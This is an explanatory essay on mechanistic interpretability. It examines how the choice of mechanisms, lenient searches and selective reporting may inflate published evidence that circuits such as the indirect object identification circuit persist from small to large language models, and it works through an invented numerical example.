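# Selection and publication bias in the evidence that neural network mechanisms persist across model scale

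## What it means to find the same mechanism in a small and a large model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights, but they do not write its computations by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand what the finished weights compute. Interpretability researchers take the finished network apart and look for pieces whose function they can describe.

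Researchers have done most of the detailed work on small networks, which need little compute to run and are easier to analyze. After describing a mechanism in a small network, they often look for it in larger ones, and many papers report finding it. Whether those reports are good evidence that mechanisms in general persist as models grow depends on how researchers picked the mechanisms, how they searched and what they published.

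### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, and many circuit papers follow the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into logits.

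Attention heads move information between tokens. A head calculates how much weight to give each token so far (its attention pattern) and copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. Neurons, which are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues had much less success explaining MLPs than heads, and the best-known mechanisms in language models consist mainly of heads.

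Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream independently. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, an attention layer therefore changes the residual stream from x to x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x). A researcher can delete or replace one term of that sum, leave the others alone, and see how this affects later parts of the model.

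### One task, and the tools for taking it apart

A mechanism is one or more parts of a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produce its behaviour on one task.

The standard example of a circuit in a language model performs a small grammatical task, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Their main measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".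 GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. The task is still in use; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, audits the sentences on which the same model goes wrong.

The most direct way to find out which of the 144 heads matter is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing what the model then does worse. Setting the output to zero is simplest, but later components may rely on its average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice.

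Removing any part of a network may do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head (a type explained below) that it found in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while the models predicted artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. For comparison, the paper zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, which did little or no damage. Induction heads evidently matter at all three sizes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, though, either something else also contributes or the search missed some of the heads, and the ablation does not show which.

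Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for this task runs as follows:

1. Run the model on an altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose right answer is "John", and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved version.
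3. Record how far the logit difference falls.
4. Repeat for every head.

The two sentences differ only in who gives the drink, so a large fall suggests that the head handles that difference rather than, say, English grammar. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original sentence into the altered one, and the two directions can disagree. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, overwriting one in the original run changes nothing because the other still works, so the experiment misses both. If both heads are necessary, restoring only one in the altered run changes nothing either. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both arrangements in real transformers.

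Patching one head at a time also rests on the assumption that a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that such experiments can be unable to detect some interactions between heads. In an idealised setting, the undetectable share of the hypotheses they considered grows from 30.0% with two heads to 71.4% with five. They also tested one important connection in the indirect object circuit directly, and there the assumption held up well. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, a result they treat as exploratory.

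Exact patching needs separate runs for each component, so it takes more compute as models get larger. Automated attribution instead uses the slope of the model's error with respect to each internal value to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It scores all the connections in a fixed number of passes, regardless of the network's size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a method of this kind, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of highest-scoring connections that recovered at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

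### The heads that researchers look for

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of patching that limits a patch's effect to one chosen route through the network. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In rough outline, when the circuit processes the John and Mary sentence, previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it. At the second "John", induction heads use that information to attend to the word after the first "John", while duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" itself. Both signal that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

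The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside these 26 heads was ablated. It is still not a complete account, because Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. Ablation can also make an important head look dispensable. When they knocked out all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name-movers, took over the copying.

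Two of the 26 heads push against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10, by studying its behavior on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, this copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does. It also explains part of the compensation after ablation, because the head has less to suppress once the name-movers stop promoting "Mary".

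In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) report successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), so researchers can't find a name-mover head in a second model by looking up the same layer and head number. They identify heads by what they do, usually with a score that measures the behaviour.

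| Head type | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | The average share of the head's attention that falls on the token just before the current one (Trott) |
| Induction | On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time, and raises its logit (Olsson and colleagues) |
| S-inhibition | Patching the route from this head to the name-movers' attention lowers the logit difference (Wang and colleagues) |
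| Name-mover | When the head attends fully to a name, that name is among the top five outputs: over 95% of the time for the three in GPT-2 small, under 20% for an average head (Wang and colleagues) |
| Successor | For more than half of a set of numbers, days, months and letters, the head promotes the next item above all others in the series (Gould and colleagues) |
| Copy-suppression | The head attends to earlier copies of a token the model is already predicting, and lowers that token's logit (McDougall and colleagues) |

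A researcher can score any head in any model for induction, but can test for S-inhibition only after finding the name-movers. Passing either check doesn't show what else a head does, and Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads often have several unrelated functions. In the indirect object circuit, the induction heads mainly mark a position, which is not the function they are named for.

### Universality, and the step from small to large

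The idea that mechanisms recur across networks is best known from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* proposed three claims: networks consist of meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis. The paper called all three "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which proved badly wrong.

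In "Zoom In", Olah et al. (2020) called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image networks. They thought a proper test would characterise several features, show that those same features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then find the same weights between them. They suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but did not know whether the simple features were typical.

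The 2020 wording does not mention size, but Gould and colleagues read it as saying that networks of different architectures and scales form common internal representations. They add that research on small models may be the best way to learn about large ones if mechanisms carry over, and that otherwise researchers would do better to build methods that work on large models directly. Elhage and colleagues had already taken the first approach, starting with models of at most two layers in the hope of finding patterns that would apply to far larger ones.

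In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In small models without MLPs, they had strong causal evidence from ablation. In the large models, they could not run complete ablations and relied mainly on correlation. Induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning jumps. They argued that the mechanism is probably the same across sizes because this is the simplest explanation for why their measurements look much alike in all models with more than one layer. They graded this argument as "Analogy". The rival explanation they found most compelling is that larger models have more heads and therefore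 room for other mechanisms, which could form at the same time and account for more of the in-context learning.

The evidence that the indirect object circuit recurs in other models is mixed. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, and found that it also has a small set of heads that directly affect the output. But not all of these heads attend to the two names, which suggested something more complex than name-moving. Tigges and colleagues later studied a different family of models and reported that the algorithm tends to recur across sizes. Both studies ran transfer tests, which search one model for a mechanism first found in another. Whether GPT-2 medium counts as a failed transfer depends on how much of the circuit has to reappear.

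Published transfer tests may overstate how often mechanisms persist, for three reasons. Researchers choose mechanisms simple enough to describe in a small model, and simple mechanisms may be the most likely to recur. Researchers also tend to search the large model for components that fill a role they already know, so they can overlook whatever is new there. Finally, those who fail to find the mechanism in a large model may never report that result.

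## Defining the persistence rate and calculating how selection inflates it

Published transfer tests can be said to overstate persistence only if there is a true rate to compare them with. The claim "mechanisms persist as models grow" doesn't define one. It is neither true nor false until someone specifies which mechanisms it covers, which two models it compares, what counts as the same mechanism, and whether trivial mechanisms count as much as important ones. Different choices can give very different persistence rates for the same two models.

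The persistence rate is the share of a stated population of small-model mechanisms that also exist in a stated larger model.

### Which mechanisms, and which models

Trott treats generalization as a sampling problem. Interpretability researchers mostly want to make claims about language models in general, but they can only study particular ones. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a finding in one instance implies about unexamined instances. The answer depends on which population the researcher wants to describe and whether the sample represents it. Cognitive science has a similar problem, because its samples have long contained too many English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. The problem may be worse in interpretability, because companies and laboratories build most models for their own commercial or research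 purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones.

To calculate a persistence rate, we have to list the mechanisms in small models, which means deciding what counts as one mechanism. The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small can be counted as one circuit, seven classes of attention head, or 26 individual heads. If a larger model had six of the seven classes, the persistence rate would be six out of seven counting by class, but might be zero out of one counting by circuit.

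A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, testing whether the circuit for one variant also explains the model's behavior on another. Only 43 of 136 pairs passed in both directions. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, either one mechanism includes the other or the two are distinct and partly overlap. In all three models tested, some pairs of indirect object identification variants failed in both directions. A researcher who finds "the" indirect object circuit in a larger model may therefore have found one of several mechanisms, depending on which sentences the dataset contained.

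Choosing the pair of models takes as much care, because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines circuits for indirect object identification, induction and factual recall at six model sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, the circuits concentrate in one or two heads, while in models with standard multi-head attention they spread across tens to hundreds. Architecture predicted how concentrated the circuits were better than size did. If a researcher finds a circuit in a small model of one type but not in a large model of the other, the result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale.

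Comparing models within one family reduces the problem. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one group trained on largely the same data and with largely the same design; Pythia is the usual example. However, a rate measured within Pythia may not hold for other families, and even within Pythia the larger models often have more layers as well as wider ones.

### What counts as the same mechanism

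Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models can correspond. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented pair of induction heads, one in a 12-layer model and one in a 24-layer model.

| Axis | What has to correspond | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both components meet the same functional definition | Match: both pass the induction test |
| Position | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Both are in layer 6, which is halfway up one model and a quarter of the way up the other |
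| Development | They form at a similar point in training | Match: both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | They interact with other components in similar ways | Match: both use the output of a previous-token head |
| Configuration | They occupy similar regions or structures in the space of weights | Unclear: the weight matrices differ in size, so someone must first choose a way to map one onto the other |

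Real mechanisms also match on some axes and not on others. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies how models link a displaced phrase to the gap it leaves, as in "which book did she read". In every size of Pythia tested, different constructions of this kind share one localized mechanism, so its function matches across the family. Its position depends on the number of layers, and it operates in earlier layers in models that have more of them. The pattern looked much the same in the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ only in the width of their internal vectors.

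Mechanisms that serve the same function at different scales can also develop differently. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trains two networks, with 0.53 million and 85.9 million parameters, on a task built from the patterns ABA and ABB. Both end up with what the paper calls a symbolic mechanism. In the smaller network, the mechanism emerges together with high accuracy. The larger one reaches 95% accuracy early by using a statistical shortcut, and the signature of the symbolic mechanism does not rise until about 6.5 times later in training. A researcher who compared the two networks at a checkpoint between those points would record a failed transfer, but would record a success at a later checkpoint. By contrast, Trott's measurements of previous-token heads in Pythia show consistent timing but inconsistent position.

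Trott regards function as the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, because different systems often do the same job in different ways. The other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are alike. Requiring only function is a reasonable default, but it is the most permissive choice, because each additional required axis can lower the persistence rate but never raise it.

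Even on a single axis, the result depends on the measure. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a long dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They paired each feature with a highly correlated one in the other model, then scored the similarity of the paired sets in two ways. The first score, for how well the two spaces line up, peaked at 0.73. The second, which compares the pattern of distances within each space, peaked at 0.22. The scales are not equivalent, but a researcher who had set a threshold of 0.5 would have called the best-matching layers similar on the first measure and dissimilar on the second.

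### Counting mechanisms or weighting them

An unweighted rate counts every mechanism equally. To learn how much of a model's behavior small-model research can explain, a researcher would instead weight each mechanism, for example by how much damage ablating it causes.

The share of neurons that persist can differ greatly from the share weighted by how much each neuron matters to the model's predictions. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through pairs of independently trained models and looked for neurons whose activations were each other's closest match by correlation. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of 36,864 MLP neurons, or 7%, had such a match in a GPT-2 model of similar size. Setting those neurons to zero sharply worsened the model's predictions. As a control, Dravid and colleagues drew five sets of unmatched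 neurons, each with the same number from the same layers, and concluded that the matched neurons were disproportionately important. Because the two models are about the same size, this comparison doesn't give a persistence rate from small to large models, but it shows why a paper should state which kind of rate it reports.

Weighting mechanisms by importance also requires choosing which model to measure importance in, because a mechanism can matter a great deal in the small model and hardly at all in the large one, where other components may perform most of the same function. The small model is the natural choice for the persistence rate, since its mechanisms form the population.

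### Persistence is not coverage

A second rate answers a different question. The coverage rate is the share of the larger model's mechanisms that have a counterpart in the smaller model. If every match is one to one, both rates have the same numerator:

persistence rate = matched mechanisms ÷ all mechanisms in the small model

coverage rate = matched mechanisms ÷ all mechanisms in the large model

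When the larger model has many more mechanisms, coverage has to be low, however well the small model's mechanisms persist.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found high persistence with low coverage, although they compared feature dictionaries of different sizes for the same model instead of two models. They trained sparse autoencoders on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to one of 131,072. If the matches are one to one, these roughly 2,900 features cover only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Even if all 4,096 had matches, coverage would be only about 3%.

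*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same gap between models. In its simplified setting, a network of width N learns a mixture of regression tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task, and the best network of width N retains the N features with the highest utility. A network of width 40 therefore keeps everything that a network of width 10 keeps and adds 30 features, so persistence is 100% and coverage is 25%. The added features have lower utility and serve rare tasks or the finer parts of complex ones.

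Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex tasks. A researcher therefore has no small-model version of the mechanisms for those tasks to start from.

Searching from small to large can never reveal a mechanism that exists only in the large model, because the search starts with a list of mechanisms from the small model and records whether each one is found. A mechanism that is absent from the small model is not on the list, so it can't appear in the results even as a failure. Running more searches of the same kind doesn't help. In the ABA and ABB experiment, for example, the tiny network never went through the statistical shortcut phase, so nobody who started from that network would have known to look for the shortcut.

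Measuring coverage requires a list of the large model's mechanisms, or a method that examines both models at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) takes the second approach. A crosscoder is a single feature dictionary trained on two models together. The standard version favors shared features, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also produced more false alarms. They then compared two chat models of about 8 billion parameters and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen. These models come from different families and differ little in size, so the result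 isn't evidence about scale. But a search that began with Llama's features alone would have missed the one in Qwen.

The distinction between persistence and coverage matters in practice. In one of their analyses, Son and colleagues matched every feature in the smaller Gemma model to its most correlated partner in the larger one, even if another feature already had that partner. This gives every small-model feature a match but can leave any number of large-model features without one. They nevertheless suggest that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the 2-billion-parameter model and deploy them "unchanged" on the 9-billion one. High persistence would support the claim that such tools keep working on what they were built for, but whether they would detect most of what goes on in the larger model depends on coverage.

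### An invented example: from 42.5% to 91%

The following numbers are invented to show how ordinary choices can turn a modest persistence rate into an impressive published one without anyone fabricating a result. Fractional counts of mechanisms are averages over many repetitions of the same process.

Suppose a small model has 200 mechanisms, 50 simple and 150 complex. In one larger model, 80% of the simple mechanisms and 30% of the complex ones persist.

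1. Among all 200 mechanisms, 50 × 0.8 = 40 simple ones and 150 × 0.3 = 45 complex ones persist. The true persistence rate is 85 ÷ 200 = 42.5%.
2. Researchers study 40 mechanisms, 30 simple and 10 complex, because simple ones are easier to describe. Of these, 30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 = 27 are present in the larger model and 13 are absent. The rate among the studied mechanisms is 27 ÷ 40 = 67.5%.
3. They search the larger model with a lenient method. It finds all 27 mechanisms that are present, and it also reports 30% of the absent ones, which adds 13 × 0.3 = 3.9. The rate of apparent success is 30.9 ÷ 40, or about 77%.
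4. They report 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Readers see 30.9 × 0.9 = 27.8 successes and 9.1 × 0.3 = 2.7 failures. The published rate is 27.8 ÷ (27.8 + 2.7), or about 91%.

Readers of this literature would meet roughly ten successes for each failure. In the full population, failures outnumber successes by about four to three.

The last two steps have a general form. Let p be the share of studied mechanisms that are present in the larger model. Let s be the sensitivity of the search, the probability that it finds a mechanism that is present, and let f be its false-match rate, the probability that it reports one that is absent. The reporting ratio r is the probability that a successful transfer gets reported, divided by the probability that a failed one does. Then:

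apparent success rate m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

published rate = r × m ÷ (r × m + 1 − m)

In the example, p is 0.675, s is 1, f is 0.3 and r is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3.

The table below compares the steps, first by applying each one alone to the true rate of 42.5%, and then by removing each one while keeping the others. An unbiased sample of 40 mechanisms would contain 10 simple and 30 complex ones.

| Step | Published rate with only this bias | Published rate with every bias except this one |
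|---|---|---|
| Choice of mechanisms | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Lenient search | 59.8% | 86.2% |
| Selective reporting | 68.9% | 77.3% |

Selective reporting inflates the published rate most here. Alone, it raises the rate only slightly more than the choice of mechanisms does, but removing it from the full chain lowers the published rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for the choice of mechanisms and 5 for the search.

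That ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If researchers reported 60% of failed transfers instead of 30%, the published rate would be 83.6%. Correcting the choice of mechanisms would then lower it by nearly 15 points, to 69.0%, while correcting the reporting would lower it by only 6. Readers therefore can't tell which problem is the most serious without knowing how many failed transfers go unreported.

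The lenient search inflates the persistence rate much more when few mechanisms persist, because there are more opportunities for a false match. It looks like the least of the three problems here because most of the studied mechanisms are present in the larger model. If none of the 40 were present, the search would still falsely match 12 of them. Readers would see 10.8 successes and 8.4 failures, for a published persistence rate of 56% when the true rate is zero.

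Some errors lower the published rate. If the search missed 20% of the mechanisms that are present, the rate in the original example would fall from 91% to 84%. A strict search combined with frank reporting of failures could understate persistence. Choosing simple mechanisms, searching leniently and withholding failures all raise the rate, so the direction of the overall bias has to be determined empirically.

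The example also has true rates other than 42.5%. If each simple mechanism were five times as important as each complex one, the weighted persistence rate would be (40 × 5 + 45) ÷ (50 × 5 + 150), or about 61%. If the larger model had 1,000 mechanisms, the 85 that persist would make up 8.5% of them, which is the coverage rate. Someone who read the published 91% as the share of the larger model that small-model research had explained would overstate that share by a factor of more than ten.

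### The same biases in other fields

Statisticians have long known the risk of selecting cases on the outcome, which means choosing what to study partly because of its likely result. Researchers seldom know in advance that a mechanism will persist, but they may choose it for a property, such as simplicity, that correlates with persistence. Trott openly chose previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough to appear in many models, and argued that if generalization is possible at all, researchers should be able to establish it for heads like these. This is a sound way to show that some mechanisms recur, but it can't be used to estimate what share of them do.

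Selecting on a related property is also easier to correct for than selecting on the outcome. In the invented example, the sample contains too many simple mechanisms, but the persistence rates within each group are right, at 80% for simple mechanisms (24 of 30) and 30% for complex ones (3 of 10). Weighting these rates by the groups' true shares gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%. If researchers had instead picked the mechanisms in each group that they already suspected would persist, reweighting by simplicity would not recover the true rate.

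Geneticists call a closely related problem ascertainment bias. Many studies of genetic variation use arrays that test for a fixed set of single-letter differences in DNA. To design an array, geneticists first look for these variants in a limited group of people or animals, called the discovery panel. A small panel is more likely to contain common variants than rare ones, and panels over-represent heavily researched populations, so arrays distort the picture of variation in other populations (*How imputation can mitigate SNP ascertainment Bias*). Arrays also account poorly for variants that are rare or absent in the panel, even if they are common in the population under study (*Modeling SNP array ascertainment with Approximate Bayesian Computation for demographic inference*).

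A small model used as the starting point for transfer tests has the same coverage problem as a discovery panel, because researchers can look elsewhere only for what they found in it. Peng and colleagues' theory suggests that the bias toward common variants may carry over too, since smaller dictionaries recover the features most prevalent in the data. Geneticists can check an array against whole-genome sequencing, which doesn't depend on a list of known variants, but interpretability researchers have no equally complete inventory of a large model.

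Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, can affect the search for a mechanism in a larger model. A researcher who knows the small-model circuit may accept a partial resemblance to it. Repeated attempts can also produce false matches, even when each attempt is fairly strict. Suppose a method falsely detects 10% of absent mechanisms, and a researcher who finds nothing tries again with another dataset and then another threshold, stopping at the first success. If the three attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, close to the 30% in the example. A high false-match rate does not prove confirmation bias, because a low threshold can produce false matches even when nobody hopes for a particular result.

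Selective reporting is also called the file drawer problem. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, describe it as scientists filing away failed investigations that they have little motivation to publish. The classic treatment, *The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results*, starts from the fact that nobody can tell how many studies in a field went unreported. In the extreme case it describes, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% go unpublished. Similarly, if no failed transfer test were reported, the published persistence rate would be 100%, whatever the true rate was.

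## Checking which mechanisms, tasks and models were chosen

In the invented example, studying mostly simple mechanisms raised the rate from 42.5% to 67.5% before anyone had searched the larger model. This bias is also the easiest of the three to check, because many papers explain why they chose their tasks and models, usually in a sentence or two of the methods section. A reader can work out from that explanation which failures the study could not have found. It is also worth recording when a paper gives no reasons.

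### Four tasks in Pythia

The usual citation for continuity across scale is the 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues. They worked with Pythia, whose developers at the research group EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model over a training run of 300 billion tokens. They followed four tasks:

- indirect object identification, the John and Mary task;
- gendered pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he";
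- greater-than, where "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32;
- subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is".

They measured performance on these tasks in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and extracted circuits from those of up to 2.8 billion, using the attribution method and the 80% threshold described earlier. Models of different sizes mostly learned a task after similar numbers of training tokens, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time as the ability or just before it. Name-mover heads, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

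For indirect object identification, they also tested whether the models use the same algorithm. They split the circuit into three steps and scored each one. The score is the effect of the heads of known types divided by the effect of all heads that could contribute to that step. For example, if the direct effects of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference add up to 3, and those of all heads add up to 4, the last step scores 75%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

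That is a respectable result for a circuit that came from a different model, GPT-2 small. But a score just over 50% means that heads of no known type account for almost half of the effect. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model also lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia with the task by making the wrong name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 small they make the right name less likely. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for gendered pronouns to 0.9 for greater-than, and Tigges and colleagues think that, as models grow, more heads take on the same roles.

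So it was mainly the division of labour between types of head that persisted. The individual heads changed even during the training of a single model. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the scores stayed stable.

Tigges and colleagues calculated these scores for only one of the paper's four tasks, so their evidence that an algorithm carries over from one model size to the next comes mostly from a single circuit.

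### What the reasons for a choice rule out

Tigges and colleagues chose the four tasks because they are "simple and feasible for even the smaller models we study", and because earlier work gave clues about how models perform them. Choosing tasks for either reason makes some kinds of failure less likely to turn up.

Choosing tasks for feasibility may hide changes in mechanism. Every model except the smallest performed about equally well on each task by the end of training, which Tigges and colleagues connect to their choice of tasks. They therefore looked for changes in mechanism on tasks where extra size had hardly changed the behaviour. If large models sometimes replace a mechanism with a better one that small models lack the capacity for, they are least likely to do so on these tasks.

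Simplicity matters because a simple task may have only a few workable solutions. For example, there are few ways to find the name that occurs only once. Tigges and colleagues warn that more complex tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and they think it "very possible" that these tasks would show different trends.

The third reason, prior study, carries over the preferences of earlier researchers. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because a simple procedure solves it, and Trott chose previous-token heads for a similar reason. The greater-than and pronoun tasks also come from circuit studies of GPT-2. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) used three well-established kinds of circuit, two of which were again indirect object identification and induction. There are therefore many more papers reporting a successful transfer than different mechanisms tested.

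The third kind of circuit in *Architecture, Not Scale*, factual recall, suggests how much the feasibility requirement can matter. The paper used 493 facts such as "The capital of France is Paris". It ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many had to be removed to damage accuracy by 80%. It did this once with all the facts a given model got right, and once with only the facts every model in the family got right.

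Disrupting recall in Pythia-6.9B took 4 ablations on the 357 facts it got right, but 93 on the 84 facts that Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B also got right. The most important heads and layers differed between the two sets. A researcher who used only questions the small model could answer would have described factual recall in the large model as spread out and missed a much more concentrated mechanism. Recall of harder facts may simply be easier to disrupt, which could explain part of the gap.

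The same counts give behavioural versions of persistence and coverage. Pythia-160M got 91 facts right, and both larger models also got 84 of those (92%) right. But these 84 are only 24% of the facts that Pythia-6.9B got right.

### Who drops out

After choosing the tasks, researchers also choose which models and components to leave out. Tigges and colleagues disclose their exclusions.

Pythia-70M received no algorithm scores because it does not learn indirect object identification. Excluding it is right for a persistence rate, because a small model without the ability has no mechanism to look for in larger models. But the exclusion also drops a case that matters for coverage, since the larger models have an ability that the smallest one lacks.

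"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" leaves Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B out of its circuit analysis because of the compute required. Its behavioural results therefore span a 170-fold range of model sizes, but its algorithm scores span only a 17.5-fold range. The two omitted models are also the ones that departed from the trend. The models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the pace of Pythia-160M. Slower learning needn't mean a different mechanism, but it is a reason to examine the circuits in these two models.

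This pattern is likely to be common. Comparisons across scale tend to leave out the largest models because they are too expensive to study, and the smallest because they fail at the task.

Heads can also be excluded. To count as a name-mover, a head had to score above 10% on the copying test described earlier. Heads below the threshold stayed in the denominator of the algorithm score, which is good practice because unknown heads then lowered the score. But the threshold is generous, since the three name-movers in GPT-2 small score above 95%. A head that scored 15% would qualify if it also affected the output.

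Tigges and colleagues scored each model only from the checkpoint at which all the component types had appeared in its circuit. The scores are good evidence that the circuit lasts once it has formed, but weaker evidence of how often it forms.

### Cherry-picking, toy tasks and a reply

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability go much further than Tigges and colleagues' own caveats. A large network has an enormous number of possible subnetworks. If researchers look through many of them and present the few that make sense, without correcting for how many they examined, their explanation can be convincing but describe a coincidence. Papers often don't explain the choice of task, so readers can't rule out that the researchers tried several and kept the one that worked.

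The critics also object to toy tasks. People can guess how a network might find the unrepeated name because they could write a program to do it themselves, but developers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. Success on toy tasks may therefore reveal little about such problems.

The charge of cherry-picking is weaker against Tigges and colleagues, who explained their choice, and Wang and colleagues, who supported the original circuit with ablations. But the objection to toy tasks applies to both, and Tigges and colleagues concede much of it.

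However, these mechanisms may be easy to describe because they do simple jobs that come up constantly in ordinary text. Training would then produce them early in models of every size, and they really would persist across scale. In that case, the selection would bias the average result without making any individual finding false.

### The quantization model

The theory behind this reply comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tries to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as it grows, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues conjecture that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, each a skill or piece of knowledge that the model either has or lacks. In this theory, some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most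 useful ones first.

If k is a quantum's rank in order of use, N is the number of parameters in the model and C is the number of parameters that one quantum takes up, then:

share of predictions that quantum k helps with ∝ 1 ÷ k^(1 + α)

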